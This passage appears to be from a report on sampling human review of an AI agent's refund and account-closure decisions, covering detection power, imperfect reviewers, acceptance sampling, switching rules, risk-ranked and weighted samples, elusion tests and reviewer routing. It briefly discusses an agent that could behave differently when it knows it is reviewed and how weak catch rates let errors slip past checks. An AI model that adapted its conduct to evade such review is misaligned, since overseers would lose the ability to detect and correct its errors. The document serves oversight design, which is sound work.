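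Smaller changes take longer to detect. The retailer would need a little over two weeks to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the error rate from 0.5% to 1%, while keeping needless investigations to about one period in twenty. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on the loss. The doubling adds 90 errors a day, which cost $2,700, so a two-week delay costs about $38,000 and a larger sample would be worth considering.

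These calculations depend on sampling from the whole period. If a courier's tracking feed fails in the afternoon and the reviewer takes the first 180 refunds of the morning, the sample will miss the failure. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) reports that the Board of Veterans' Appeals had corrected a similar gap by including decisions made near the end of the fiscal year in its sampling. The software should also select cases after the agent has decided them, so that the agent's process can't depend on whether a person will look.

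### Estimates from imperfect reviewers

Without a second person to confirm the errors, the retailer knows only the share of refunds that its reviewers flag. Like the rejection rates for plans and commands, this share equals p × h + (1 − p) × f, where f is the false-alarm rate. At the retailer's assumed values, reviewers correctly flag 0.35% of the refunds in the sample and wrongly flag almost 1%. The flagged share is 1.35%, nearly three times the true error rate, and about three quarters of the flags are false alarms.

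*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relationship for language models that grade other models' answers, and shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. In the retailer's terms, the flagged share is too high when p is below f/(1 − h + f) and too low when p is above that value. With a catch rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the crossover is at 3.2%.

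This bias makes changes in the error rate look smaller than they are. When the error rate rises sixfold, from 0.5% to 3%, the flagged share only slightly more than doubles, from 1.35% to 3.07%. A manager who relied on unconfirmed flags would need three days instead of two to detect the rise by the usual statistical standards.

If h and f are known, a correction published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 recovers the true rate:

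p = (flagged share − f)/(h − f)

For the retailer, (1.345% − 1%)/(70% − 1%) gives 0.5%, the true error rate. In a low-error class, the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. If the retailer assumes f is 1%, the formula gives an error rate of 0.93% when f is really 1.3%, and zero when f is really 0.65%. Measuring f to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 correct refunds.

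Statistical uncertainty adds to the problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/(h − f)², and that epidemiologists have long cautioned against applying the correction indiscriminately. This factor is about 2 for the retailer, but it would be 63 if the catch rate were 13.6%. The paper also warns against using one set of measured values to compare two models when the judge's accuracy differs between them. The retailer would make that mistake if it assumed that its reviewers still caught 70% of errors when a new agent's errors were subtler than the old one's.

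It is much simpler to have a second, more careful reviewer check everything the first one flags, which is two or three refunds a day in a 1% sample. This removes most of the false alarms, and the retailer can then divide the confirmed errors by n × h. It still needs an estimate of h, which a later section covers.

The correction formula doesn't work when the automated check flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, tested an automated check on a food-ordering agent used by a coffee brand in Singapore. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch of test orders, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, a check that catches none of 23 defects has a catch rate of at most about 13%. Given a flagged share of zero, however, the formula returns an error rate of zero or less.

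An automated check can pass a conversation for reasons that have little to do with the grading model's judgement. In a set of 220 conversations, the model that graded the agent noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check ignored these notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. It is worth confirming that a process can report errors before a manager relies on a report that shows none.

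Reviewers vary too much to safely assume a single h and f. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether medical cases involved an adverse event. Their estimated catch rates ranged from 6% to 93%, with a mean of 65%, and their false-alarm rates averaged 18%. Those cases were hard, and nearly half did involve an adverse event, so the figures don't transfer to refunds. But a reviewer who did have the average rates would flag about 18% of the retailer's small refunds, and almost all of the flags would be wrong.

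### Acceptance sampling

A factory that buys parts has to decide from a sample whether to accept a whole delivery, and the retailer faces a similar decision about a day's refunds. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks n randomly chosen items and accepts the lot if at most c of them are defective. If q is the chance of finding a defect in one item, then

chance of acceptance = Σ (n choose i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i), summed over i from 0 to c

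The operating characteristic curve plots this chance against the lot's true defect rate. *Statistical Quality Control* traces the name to the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories shortly before the Second World War. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the highest tolerable defect rate and then drop straight to zero. Real curves slope because only complete inspection by perfect inspectors achieves this ideal.

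Because the curve slopes, an inspector sometimes rejects a good lot and sometimes accepts a bad one. The chance of the first error is called the producer's risk, and the chance of the second is the consumer's risk. The designer of a plan chooses a defect rate that should usually pass and a higher one that should usually fail. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the conventional limits as 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk. In one of its examples, inspectors check 134 items from a lot of 1,000 and accept the lot if they find no more than three defects. A lot with 1% defects passes 97% of the time, and a lot with 5% passes 8% of the time.

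A plan that accepts a lot only if the sample has no defects can reject many lots without making the accepted ones much better. *Statistical Quality Control* describes a buyer who takes 5 items from each lot of 50 and rejects the lot if any are defective. When 4% of the supplier's output is defective at random, the buyer rejects 18.5% of the lots, but 3.6% of the items in the accepted lots are still defective.

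Suppose the retailer wants to pass a day on which 0.5% of small refunds are wrong and fail one on which 3% are. If reviewers caught every error, a sample of 223 refunds would be enough, with up to three errors allowed. At a catch rate of 0.7, the plan needs 320 refunds. The table gives the operating characteristic curve of the 320-refund plan for three catch rates, assuming that a second person confirms each error.

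| True error rate | Day passes, catch rate 100% | Day passes, catch rate 70% | Day passes, catch rate 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 60% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 12% | 35% | 99% |
| 3% | 1% | 10% | 96% |
| 5% | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | 82% |

When reviewers miss errors, the curve stretches to the right and bad days pass more often. If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, the plan is nearly useless, even though the retailer inspects just as many refunds. False alarms make normal days fail instead. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the retailer would fail 62% of normal days if it counted every flag without confirming it.

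Reviewing 320 refunds takes 640 minutes, more than a third of the retailer's daily capacity. The retailer could instead treat two days' refunds as one lot, which is nearly the same as taking the 1% sample described earlier. Sampling in two stages would also save time. *Attribute Sampling Plans* replaces the sample of 134 with a first sample of 88, followed by a second 88 only if the first gives an unclear result. This gives about the same protection, but reduces the average number inspected to about 106 for a lot with 1% defects.

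The analogy doesn't hold when a lot fails inspection, because a factory can send bad parts back but the refunds have already reached customers. For administrative records, *Attribute Sampling Plans* suggests inspecting every item from the failed period and redoing the wrong ones. This can guarantee that the average remaining error rate stays within a limit. With lots of 2,000, samples of 50 and up to two errors allowed, that limit is about 2.7%, whatever the original rate. The guarantee assumes that inspectors miss nothing, and their work grows with the original error rate. They would check about 815 of every 2,000 items on average if 4.5% were wrong, and about 1,780 if 10% were. The retailer can't recheck 18,000 refunds, so after a failed day it should look for the cause and then reopen the refunds that the cause affected.

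### Fixed shares in medicine and government

Rechecking cervical smears closely resembles the retailer's problem. Cytotechnologists examine the slides, most of which are normal, and a slide read as normal usually gets no further review. The CDC reported that a recheck generally finds precancerous changes or cancer in under 1% of the slides first read as normal.

US laboratories must recheck at least 10% of negative slides. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2021) applies the 10% to each cytotechnologist separately, so a laboratory's average can't mask one person's poor work. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, has a similar requirement. *CAP Today* reports that a revision extended it to slides examined because of a positive virus test.

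Reviewing a fixed percentage gives uneven protection here too. If 10% of negative slides are rechecked, someone who reads 5,000 a year has 500 rechecked. If all 500 are correct, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on that person's error rate. For a colleague who reads 500 a year, only 50 are rechecked, and the bound is 6% even if all are correct. Federal inspectors reduce this problem by setting a minimum count. According to CDC, they re-examine at least 0.1% of a laboratory's annual volume but never fewer than 100 slides.

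*Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears* reports that staff at one laboratory rechecked 3,097 of 31,914 slides over nine months and found seven errors in the original readings. If the rechecked slides were typical, the rest contained about 65 more errors. The recheckers themselves made two mistakes. The paper's title calls the scheme worthwhile. It may well be for estimating the error rate, which it puts at roughly 0.1% to 0.5%, but it left about nine tenths of the errors undetected.

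Even an error rate that low can hide a serious problem. CDC gives the example of a laboratory that finds 20 abnormal slides in 1,000 and misses 5 among the other 980. Only 0.5% of its negative results are wrong, but it has missed 20% of the women with abnormal cells. CDC considers that a laboratory may need investigating if it misses more than 20%. The retailer should likewise measure what share of fraudulent claims its agent pays, in addition to what share of its payments are wrong.

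British laboratories chose differently because they aimed to catch errors. According to *Technological advances*, a history of screening in Wales, laboratories there gave every negative slide a quick second look, standardised at 60 seconds, because evidence showed that this prevented missed cases at least as well as a full recheck of 10%. By the formula for escaped errors, a quick look at everything catches more than a full look at a tenth if its catch rate is more than a tenth as high. In pooled results from several laboratories, the quick look caught nearly five times as many errors. A quick look at everything wouldn't work for small refunds, because spreading the retailer's 1,800 minutes over 18,000 refunds leaves six seconds each, too little time to open a delivery record.

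Other programmes review a small share of cases only to measure error. In *Inclusion of HPV testing in routine cervical cancer screening*, German researchers invited a random 5% of women with two negative tests for a closer examination, to estimate how much serious disease the tests had missed. A Chinese study, *Status and epidemiological characteristics of high-risk human papillomavirus infection in multiple centers*, had experts recheck 20% of positive smears and 5–10% of negative ones. Laboratories may also recheck patients they consider high-risk. In a survey by Goyal (2025), *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology*, 78.5% of 492 laboratories counted women with untreated abnormal results from the previous year as high-risk. Laboratories have to keep the results of these high-risk rechecks separate from the random sample, or the estimated error rate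 will be too high.

In the longest-running government example, staff attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals reviewed a random 5–10% of draft decisions for nearly 15 years, before the Board began setting its sample by count. They sent the judge a memo about any legal error in time to correct it. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found that the review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed cases is unusually trustworthy because the Board chose the cases at random.

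Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the goals of reporting high accuracy and correcting errors conflicted. The Board still counts only mistakes that it considers "undebatable". According to GAO's 2023 testimony, a majority of the reviewing attorneys and their chief must agree before they report an error, and the judge may then leave it uncorrected. A narrow definition of error lowers the catch rate however the review is done.

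The Board's published accuracy rate was hard to interpret. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* notes that the Board reported 94% accuracy for 2018, when it decided 62% more cases than in 2017. David Ames, one of Ho's co-authors, called the figure "essentially arbitrary", according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019). GAO found that the court above the Board sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed over three later fiscal years. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so this isn't the Board's overall error rate, but it suggests that the Board's reviewers and the court defined error differently.

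Ordinary misses also occur in such reviews. The inspector general for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) estimated that reviewers missed an error they should have found in 9,900 of 28,400 quality reviews of benefit claims, or 35%. The catch rate can't be calculated from this figure because it is a share of reviews, not of errors.

### Who bears the errors that nobody reviews

One objection to sampling is that it leaves most of the harm in place. A 1% sample of Class A misses more than 89 of the 90 daily errors, and a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused isn't helped by the retailer knowing that such refusals are rare.

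Appeals don't fully answer this, because many people never appeal, and Cigna expected that most of its patients wouldn't. In a related argument about civil courts, where many people have no lawyer, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) contend that due process must include the institutional work of keeping decisions accurate at scale, as well as opportunities for those who can use them. A random sample helps with that work because it is as likely to include someone who would never complain as someone who would.

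Reviewing a sample helps the people outside it only if the organisation acts on what it finds. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, argues that due process means little when errors are rampant and no sound system exists to detect and correct them. The Board had a system for detecting errors, but its decisions did no better on appeal. If the retailer's reviewer finds one refund refused because of a misread tracking code, the retailer should search for every refusal with that code and correct them all. Where the harm is too serious to leave to such a search, as with account closures, someone should review every decision instead of a sample.

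*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) uses a random sample to control errors among items that no expert sees. A model labels cells in tissue images and lists the plausible cell types for each. The software accepts a label without review only if the list has at most one type. Experts check a random 10% of each batch. If the lists leave out the right type too often, the software makes them longer, so it accepts fewer labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that this keeps the long-run error rate among unchecked cells below a chosen limit, even if the images change over time. In their experiments, up to 70% of cells skipped expert review.

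The error limit in those experiments was 10%, far above the error rate of a low-error class, and the guarantee holds over the long run, not on any particular day. The model must also produce useful estimates of its uncertainty. Still, the method directly links the sample to which decisions take effect without review, unlike the Board's programme.

### Small groups inside a good average

A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose 2% of the retailer's small refunds, or 360 a day, come from customers who write in a language that the agent handles poorly, and 10% of these are wrong. This group then accounts for 36 of the 90 daily errors. The error rate is 0.3% for everyone else and still 0.5% overall.

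A 1% sample includes only three or four of these customers a day. But after 30 days, the reviewer will have checked 108 of their refunds and found about 8 errors, compared with 11 errors in nearly 5,300 refunds for everybody else. The difference is clear if the retailer records each customer's language and breaks down the results by language. Zhang, Huang and Jin's method can likewise hold the error rate below the limit within each cell type, including rare ones, but someone has to define the types beforehand.

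The rule of three applies to each group separately. To rule out an error rate above 5% at a catch rate of 0.7, the retailer needs 86 reviewed refunds with no error found from each group it wants to protect. Ten groups would take 860 refunds, or nearly five days of one reviewer's time. If the retailer compares many groups, a few will look bad by chance, and it should take a fresh sample from those before changing anything. The average will hide any group that nobody thought to define, and complaints may be the first sign that it exists.

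## Aiming the sample and changing its size

A fixed 1% sample takes 180 of the retailer's small refunds each day, however many of the refunds are wrong. It is as likely to pick a ten-year customer's first claim as a new account's fourth claim this month. Reviewers would stop more errors if the sample grew when they found errors and favoured the refunds most likely to be wrong.

### Checking more after an error

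In 1943 Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a plan for inspecting goods that come off a production line one after another. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes this plan, CSP-1, and many later variations. It has three steps:

1. Check every item until i items in a row are correct.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the items.
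3. At the first error, go back to step 1.

Suppose each item is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and let q = 1 − p. Full checking lasts for u items on average and sampling for v items, where

u = (1 − q^i)/(p × q^i)

v = 1/(f × p)

An item ends the sampling only if the inspector selects it and it is wrong, which has probability f × p. In the formula for u, q^i is the chance that i items in a row are all correct, so full checking drags on when that chance is small. The inspector checks all of the first u items but only f × v of the next v, so

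average share checked = (u + f × v)/(u + v)

With i = 100 and f = 5%, an error rate of 0.5% leads to full checking of about 130 items and then sampling from the next 4,000, so the inspector checks 8% of the total. At an error rate of 3%, runs of 100 correct items are rare, so full checking lasts for about 668 items and sampling for 667. The share checked rises to 53% without a manager having to notice the problem first.

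If inspectors correct every error they find, the plan also limits how many errors remain. With these settings, the average share of items still wrong peaks at 1.5%, when the original error rate is about 2.5%. Above that rate, the extra checking removes more errors than the higher error rate adds.

Dodge assumed a constant error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan guarantees a different limit without this assumption. That limit is (1/f − 1)/(1/f + i), or 15.8% here. Hryniewicz explains that reaching it would take an "evil demon" who makes only correct items during full checking and only wrong ones during sampling. Critics call this unrealistic, which is true for a factory, but fraudsters who could tell when the retailer had stopped checking everything would behave in much the same way.

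The retailer couldn't use CSP-1 unmodified on small refunds. If refunds arrive evenly around the clock, the agent decides 100 of them in eight minutes, and one reviewer needs 200 minutes to check them. By then the agent has decided 2,400 more. The retailer would have to hold new refunds during full checking or accept a higher sampling rate. Hryniewicz describes plans with several sampling levels, which lower the rate step by step as good results accumulate. The retailer could move between 1%, 2% and 5%, although reviewing 5% of small refunds would take all of its five reviewers' time.

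Hryniewicz considers the plan's weakest point to be that a single error brings back full checking. At an error rate of 0.5%, which is normal for small refunds, this would happen about four times a day. Under CSP-2, a 1951 revision, the inspector keeps sampling after an error and returns to full checking only if there is another among the next k sampled items. With k = 100, full checking would begin about once a day, and the share checked would fall from 8% to 6%. However, CSP-2 also responds less strongly when errors become more common. At an error rate of 3%, the share checked is 36% instead of 53%. CSP-3 therefore adds a check of the four items that follow an error, in case it is the start of a burst.

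### Switching rules for whole lots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a similar system for goods that arrive in lots. Its standard ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (third edition, 2026), also applies to records and administrative procedures. Inspectors start at a normal level of inspection and move between levels depending on how many recent lots have passed. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* and Instron's *Acceptance Sampling*, a page of software documentation, give the main rules.

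| Current level | What happens | Next level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two lots fail within five or fewer in a row | Tightened |
| Tightened | Five lots in a row pass | Normal |
| Tightened | Five lots fail | Sampling stops |
| Normal | The switching score reaches 30, production is steady and the responsible authority agrees | Reduced |
| Reduced | One lot fails, or production becomes irregular | Normal |

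These thresholds date from the previous edition, and ISO's list of main changes for 2026 includes no change to them. For single-sample plans that allow at most one error, each lot that passes adds 2 to the switching score and each failure resets it to zero, so it takes 15 passes in a row to reach 30.

The retailer could treat each day's small refunds as a lot. When sampling stops under the ISO rules, the producer has to improve the process before sampling can resume. The retailer should likewise stop the agent from issuing small refunds until somebody has fixed the agent, because checking them all would take 100 reviewers.

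The 2026 edition adds an option to skip whole lots. In ISO's final draft from 2025, an inspector may start skipping after ten lots with good results, and then inspects two lots in five, chosen at random. This suits a machine that wears out gradually better than it suits software, because a single update can change an agent's error rate overnight. If the retailer skipped days this way and the error rate rose to 3%, an average of one and a half days would pass before the next inspected day, at a cost of about $20,000. At a minimum, normal inspection should resume after every update to the agent.

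### When reviewers miss errors or have a reason to

All of these rules depend on the errors reviewers find, so a low catch rate weakens them. We can calculate the effect by replacing p with p × h in the formulas for u and v, where h is the catch rate. The table shows the results for CSP-1 with i = 100 and f = 5%.

| Catch rate | Share checked when 0.5% are wrong | Share checked when 3% are wrong | Share still wrong, out of that 3% |
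|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 53% | 1.4% |
| 70% | 7% | 31% | 2.4% |
| 13.6% | 5% | 7% | 3.0% |

At the catch rate from Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the error rate can rise sixfold and the amount of checking hardly changes.

Rules that cut review after good results are riskier still. Suppose the retailer uses its 320-refund plan, in which a day passes if reviewers confirm no more than three errors, and shrinks the sample after 15 passes in a row. If 0.5% of refunds are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, the chance that every day in a given 15-day period passes is about 66%. If 3% are wrong and reviewers catch 13.6%, the chance is still about 51%, so the retailer could cut back on review while the agent was making errors at six times its usual rate.

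False alarms increase the amount of review. With a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, reviewers following CSP-1 would check 17% of refunds at the normal error rate instead of 7%. A second person should therefore confirm an error before it changes the level of review.

Reviewers may also hesitate to report an error if they know it will bring more work. Under CSP-1, one report leads to at least 200 minutes of full checking, and to about 22 hours on average if 3% of refunds are wrong. A reviewer who lets a doubtful refund through avoids that work. Managers face a similar temptation if failed days count against them, and could define errors as narrowly as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did. This is an argument from incentives, and how much these temptations lower catch rates in practice is unknown. The retailer can reduce the temptation by giving the extra checking to other staff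 and by not telling reviewers which level of review is in force.

### Reviewing the riskiest decisions first

Reviewers can find more errors in the same time if software ranks decisions by how likely they are to be wrong. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tested such a ranking for software that screens job applicants. Barach's program scores each candidate twice with the same hiring model, the second time as if the candidate belonged to the favoured group for sex, race and age. It then ranks decisions by the difference between the two scores. A candidate counts as harmed if the model rejected them the first time but would have advanced them the second.

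The top-ranked 5% of decisions contained 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% in a random selection of the same size. Harmed candidates made up 0.9% of the 14,653 decisions, or about 132 people, and about 73 of them were in the 733 top-ranked decisions. The higher prevalence in that group, 10%, should also make human reviewers less likely to miss them.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the top 1% of ranked decisions, which contained half of the harmed candidates. The next 4% added only 5 percentage points, about as many as a random selection would have added. Finding 80% of the harmed candidates required reviewing 34% of all decisions, and finding 90% required reviewing 54%.

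Barach trained the hiring models for the study and did not use any employer's system. The main model used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for advancing to the next stage of hiring. A second dataset covered criminal defendants. No people reviewed the decisions, so the 55% is the share of harmed candidates who appeared on the list. Reviewers might not have recognised the harm.

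The study also defines harm using the same two scores as the ranking, which makes the definition circular. An auditor with those scores could list every candidate whose rejection would have become an advance, and would find 100% of the harmed candidates in 0.9% of the decisions. We therefore can't tell from the study what share of unfair rejections this method would find at a real company. The study is stronger evidence that a ranking can concentrate rare cases than that this ranking finds unfair rejections.

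Choosing decisions for review by a plausible ranking can also work worse than choosing them at random. An earlier version of Barach's method ranked decisions by how much of a candidate's score came from protected traits such as sex. It did worse than chance at finding the decisions those traits had changed, with an AUC of 0.265, because it ignored how close the candidate was to the cut-off. The new ranking had an AUC of 0.963. Ranking candidates only by how close they were to the cut-off, with no measure of bias, gave an AUC of 0.883.

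If the retailer had a score that put half of the day's 90 small-refund errors in the top 1%, reviewers checking those 180 refunds would catch about 31 errors, fifty times as many as in a random 180. A real score would probably do much worse. But if errors were only five times as common among the refunds it picked as in the whole class, the reviewers would still catch about three a day instead of 0.63.

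### Errors that the ranking does not expect

A risk score is built from mistakes that someone has already seen or thought of. If a courier's tracking feed fails and lists delivered parcels as lost, the resulting refunds look ordinary and rank low. Reviewers who work only from the top of the list will never see them. Retraining the score on those reviewers' findings won't help, because the findings contain none of the new errors.

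A score that worked on earlier data can also stop working. Zhang and colleagues divided an image of more than 100,000 pancreas cells into 206 regions. The mix of cell types and the model's scores for cells of the same type both changed from region to region, sometimes abruptly. Their method therefore keeps sending a random share of every batch to experts.

Lawyers have long had to deal with errors that a search doesn't find. In a US lawsuit, each side must search its files, which may contain millions of documents, and hand over those relevant to the other side's requests. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which experienced lawyers believed that their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%. Checking the search results more carefully would not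 have revealed this, because the missing documents were not in them.

Legal teams now often look in the discard pile with an elusion test. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* describes the sample as a random selection from all the documents that nobody plans to hand over or review. The elusion rate is the share of this sample that turns out to be relevant, and Relativity's *Review validation statistics* calls it the "error rate of the discard pile". Multiplying it by the size of the pile gives an estimate of how many relevant documents the search missed, so

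share found = found/(found + elusion rate × number discarded)

A low elusion rate can be misleading on its own. If 1% of 100,000 discarded documents are relevant, the search missed 1,000. That means it found 90% of all relevant documents if it found 9,000, but only 20% if it found 250.

Courts sometimes order the test. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent case, the two sides disputed whether the plaintiff had handed over all the relevant emails, according to the law firm Sidley. The plaintiff had to review a sample of the discarded documents, hand over any relevant ones, and disclose how many documents were discarded, how many it sampled and how many relevant ones it found, according to the text of the case on FindLaw. The retailer's managers should ask for the same three numbers about refunds that rank too low for targeted review.

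e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) describes a stricter version, in which the search passes only if the sample contains no relevant documents at all. The blog's author applied this to highly relevant documents only, so that a trivial miss would not fail the search. Even then, by the rule of three, a clean sample of 1,500 from a million discarded documents is compatible with 2,000 missed ones.

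An elusion test doesn't reveal every mistake reviewers make on the documents they see. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* therefore recommends also sampling both the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they marked not relevant. For the retailer, this means rechecking a few of the high-risk refunds that a reviewer approved. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the software company Relativity, add that a pattern among the missed documents is a sign of trouble even if the numbers look good. For example, three missed refunds from the same courier deserve more attention than three unrelated ones.

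### Combining a risk list with a random sample

The retailer can review the riskiest decisions and still measure the overall error rate, as long as it weights each error correctly. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and a risk score flags 100 of them. Reviewers check all 100 and find 20 errors. They also check a random 1% of the other 9,900 (99 decisions) and find one error.

Each error in the flagged group stands only for itself. The error in the random sample stands for 100, because every unflagged decision had a 1 in 100 chance of selection. The estimate is therefore 20 + 100 = 120 errors. In general,

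estimated errors = sum of 1/π over every error found

where π is the chance that the decision had of being selected for review. Without the weights, a manager would see 21 errors among 199 reviewed decisions, conclude that 10.6% of all decisions were wrong, and expect more than 1,000 errors.

The estimate of 120 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23 to 565, because most of it rests on one decision. If reviewers checked 5% of the unflagged decisions and found five errors, the estimate would still be 120, but the interval would narrow to about 50 to 250. Even the first result is useful, because it suggests that the risk score may have found only about a sixth of the errors. From the 20 errors on the flagged list alone, reviewers could easily have thought the score was working well.

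These figures assume that reviewers catch every error. If they catch 70% in both groups, the estimate rises to 171. They will probably catch a smaller share in the random sample, where errors are rarer, so using one rate for both groups is likely to make the estimate too low.

The retailer could also use more than two groups, for example by reviewing all high-risk refunds, 10% of medium-risk ones and 1% of the rest. The software must record each refund's chance of selection at the time of sampling, because that chance is hard to reconstruct after the score has changed. No refund should have a chance of zero, since the sample would then contain no information about refunds like it. A very small chance is also a problem, because a single error in a refund with a one-in-a-thousand chance adds 1,000 to the estimate.

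### Sampling customer groups separately

With the same weights, the retailer can look more closely at a small group of customers, such as those who write in a language the agent handles poorly. In the earlier example, 10% of these customers' refunds were wrong.

In a stratified sample, the retailer divides the refunds into groups and draws from each one separately. With the same 180 reviews a day, it could check 36 refunds from the language group, instead of three or four, and 144 from everyone else.

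| | Language group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds a day | 360 | 17,640 |
| Refunds reviewed | 36 | 144 |
| Sampling rate | 10% | 0.8% |
| Weight of each error found | 10 | 122.5 |
| Errors caught a day, at a catch rate of 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

The retailer would now get the 86 reviews it needs from the language group in three days instead of 24. The estimate for everyone else would become only slightly less precise. But the retailer has to apply the weights when it combines the groups, because the unweighted results would give an overall error rate of 2.2% instead of 0.5%.

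Sampling by group is a good way to check whether the agent treats one group worse, but may be a poor way to find individual mistakes. In Barach's study, at a 5% review rate, selecting candidates because they belonged to a disadvantaged group found no more of the harmed ones than random selection did. The language group in this example is different because its error rate is twenty times the average. Barach also recommends keeping data on protected traits away from the system that makes the decisions, so that the audit doesn't introduce new bias.

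If the retailer adjusts its sampling rate based on results, it should adjust each group's rate separately. ISO requires something similar when goods come from different producers or production processes. Under a single rule for all small refunds, the rate would depend mainly on results from the 98% of refunds outside the language group.

### Keeping the selection unpredictable

Hryniewicz lists three ways to sample one item in n. An inspector can select each item independently with probability 1/n, take every nth item, or pick one at random from each block of n. If the inspector takes every nth item, anyone who counts the items can predict which ones will be inspected. With blocks, people can know that the rest of a block won't be inspected once one item has been selected. Independent selection avoids both problems, but the number of items to inspect varies. A 1% sample of small refunds would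 contain between about 154 and 206 on most days.

A risk rule is easier to evade than a random sample. If reviewers check every refund above $50, dishonest customers will learn to claim $49. The retailer should keep such limits secret and review a larger share of the refunds just below them. It should also pay reviewed and unreviewed refunds after the same delay, since customers could otherwise work out which claims reviewers check.

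Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell why a refund is in their queue. If they know it came from the random sample, they will expect it to be correct and may approve it with barely a glance. In the example with 10,000 decisions, about 1% of the random sample is wrong, but when it is mixed with the flagged decisions, more than 10% of the combined queue is wrong.

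## Sending each decision to the person who answers for it

Once the retailer has chosen which decisions to review, it has to choose who reviews them. So far, any of its five reviewers could take any refund or account closure. The retailer could instead send each decision to the person accountable for it.

Accountability has four parts. One person's name is on the decision. That person knows the case, or has the records and time to learn it. They have the authority to refuse the action. And they face consequences if the decision turns out badly, even just having to explain it to a manager. Sluga's *Hour of Judgment* defines accountability more narrowly, as the use of external scrutiny to bring about desired behaviour. But scrutiny can't help much if the reviewer lacks the other parts. If the former directors' account is right, Cigna's doctors had their names on the denials and the authority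 to overrule the software, but knew almost nothing about the patients. A support worker who must confirm the closure of a customer's account may know the customer well but lack the authority to stop it.

### Three ways to route a decision

In a shared queue, any member of a team may take the next item. Routing by ownership sends each item to the person accountable for it, such as the manager responsible for one region's customers. Routing by expertise sends it to the person most likely to judge it correctly. The regional manager knows the customers, but a colleague may be better at spotting a false claim about a lost parcel.

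In theory, a shared queue is fastest. Suppose four of the retailer's reviewers handle its 200 daily account closures, which arrive at random over a six-hour day and take four minutes each on average. By standard queueing formulas, a closure waits about five minutes if each reviewer has a separate queue and about half a minute if they share one, because no reviewer sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. The formulas assume that a free reviewer always takes the next item, but people with other work may leave it for somebody else.

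### When everyone could do it

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less obliged to act when other people could act instead. Even purely self-interested people would behave this way. In the volunteer's dilemma, a model that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published in 1985, any of n people can do a task that only one of them needs to do. Doing it costs that person c, and everyone gains b once somebody has done it. Let q be the chance that a given person leaves the task alone. If the n people can't coordinate and all behave alike, q settles where doing the task and leaving it are equally attractive:

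b − c = b × (1 − q^(n − 1))

The chance that nobody does the task is therefore

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If the burden of doing the task is a tenth of the benefit, a person alone always does it. The chance that nobody does it is 1% with two people, 5.6% with five and 7.7% with ten.

People in groups may also put less effort into the tasks they do take on, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski. People in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone, and made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

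### Naming one reviewer at Meta

At Meta, at least one other engineer must accept a code change before it goes further. An engineer who doesn't know whom to ask can send the change to a whole team. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) tested having software also name one person. They randomly split 12,500 engineers into two halves. In one half, whenever an engineer had asked only a team, the software added one of its three top-ranked reviewers to the request.

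Changes in that half spent 11.6% less time waiting for review or under review. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly. One engineer worried that the named reviewers would neglect their other reviews, so Rigby and colleagues checked changes that already had a named reviewer and found no significant delay.

The experiment did not measure how many defects the reviewers caught. Since they spent about as long on each change, there is little reason to expect a large difference. The software also chose people who knew the author's work, so some of the gain may come from asking a more suitable person. Naming a random team member would have separated that effect from the effect of naming one person.

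Assigning each item to a named reviewer matters most when reviewing is a side task, as it is for Meta's engineers. The retailer's reviewers do nothing else. Its software could assign each item by name to the next free reviewer, which would keep the shorter waits of a shared queue and stop reviewers from leaving items to their colleagues.

### Whether accountable people catch more errors

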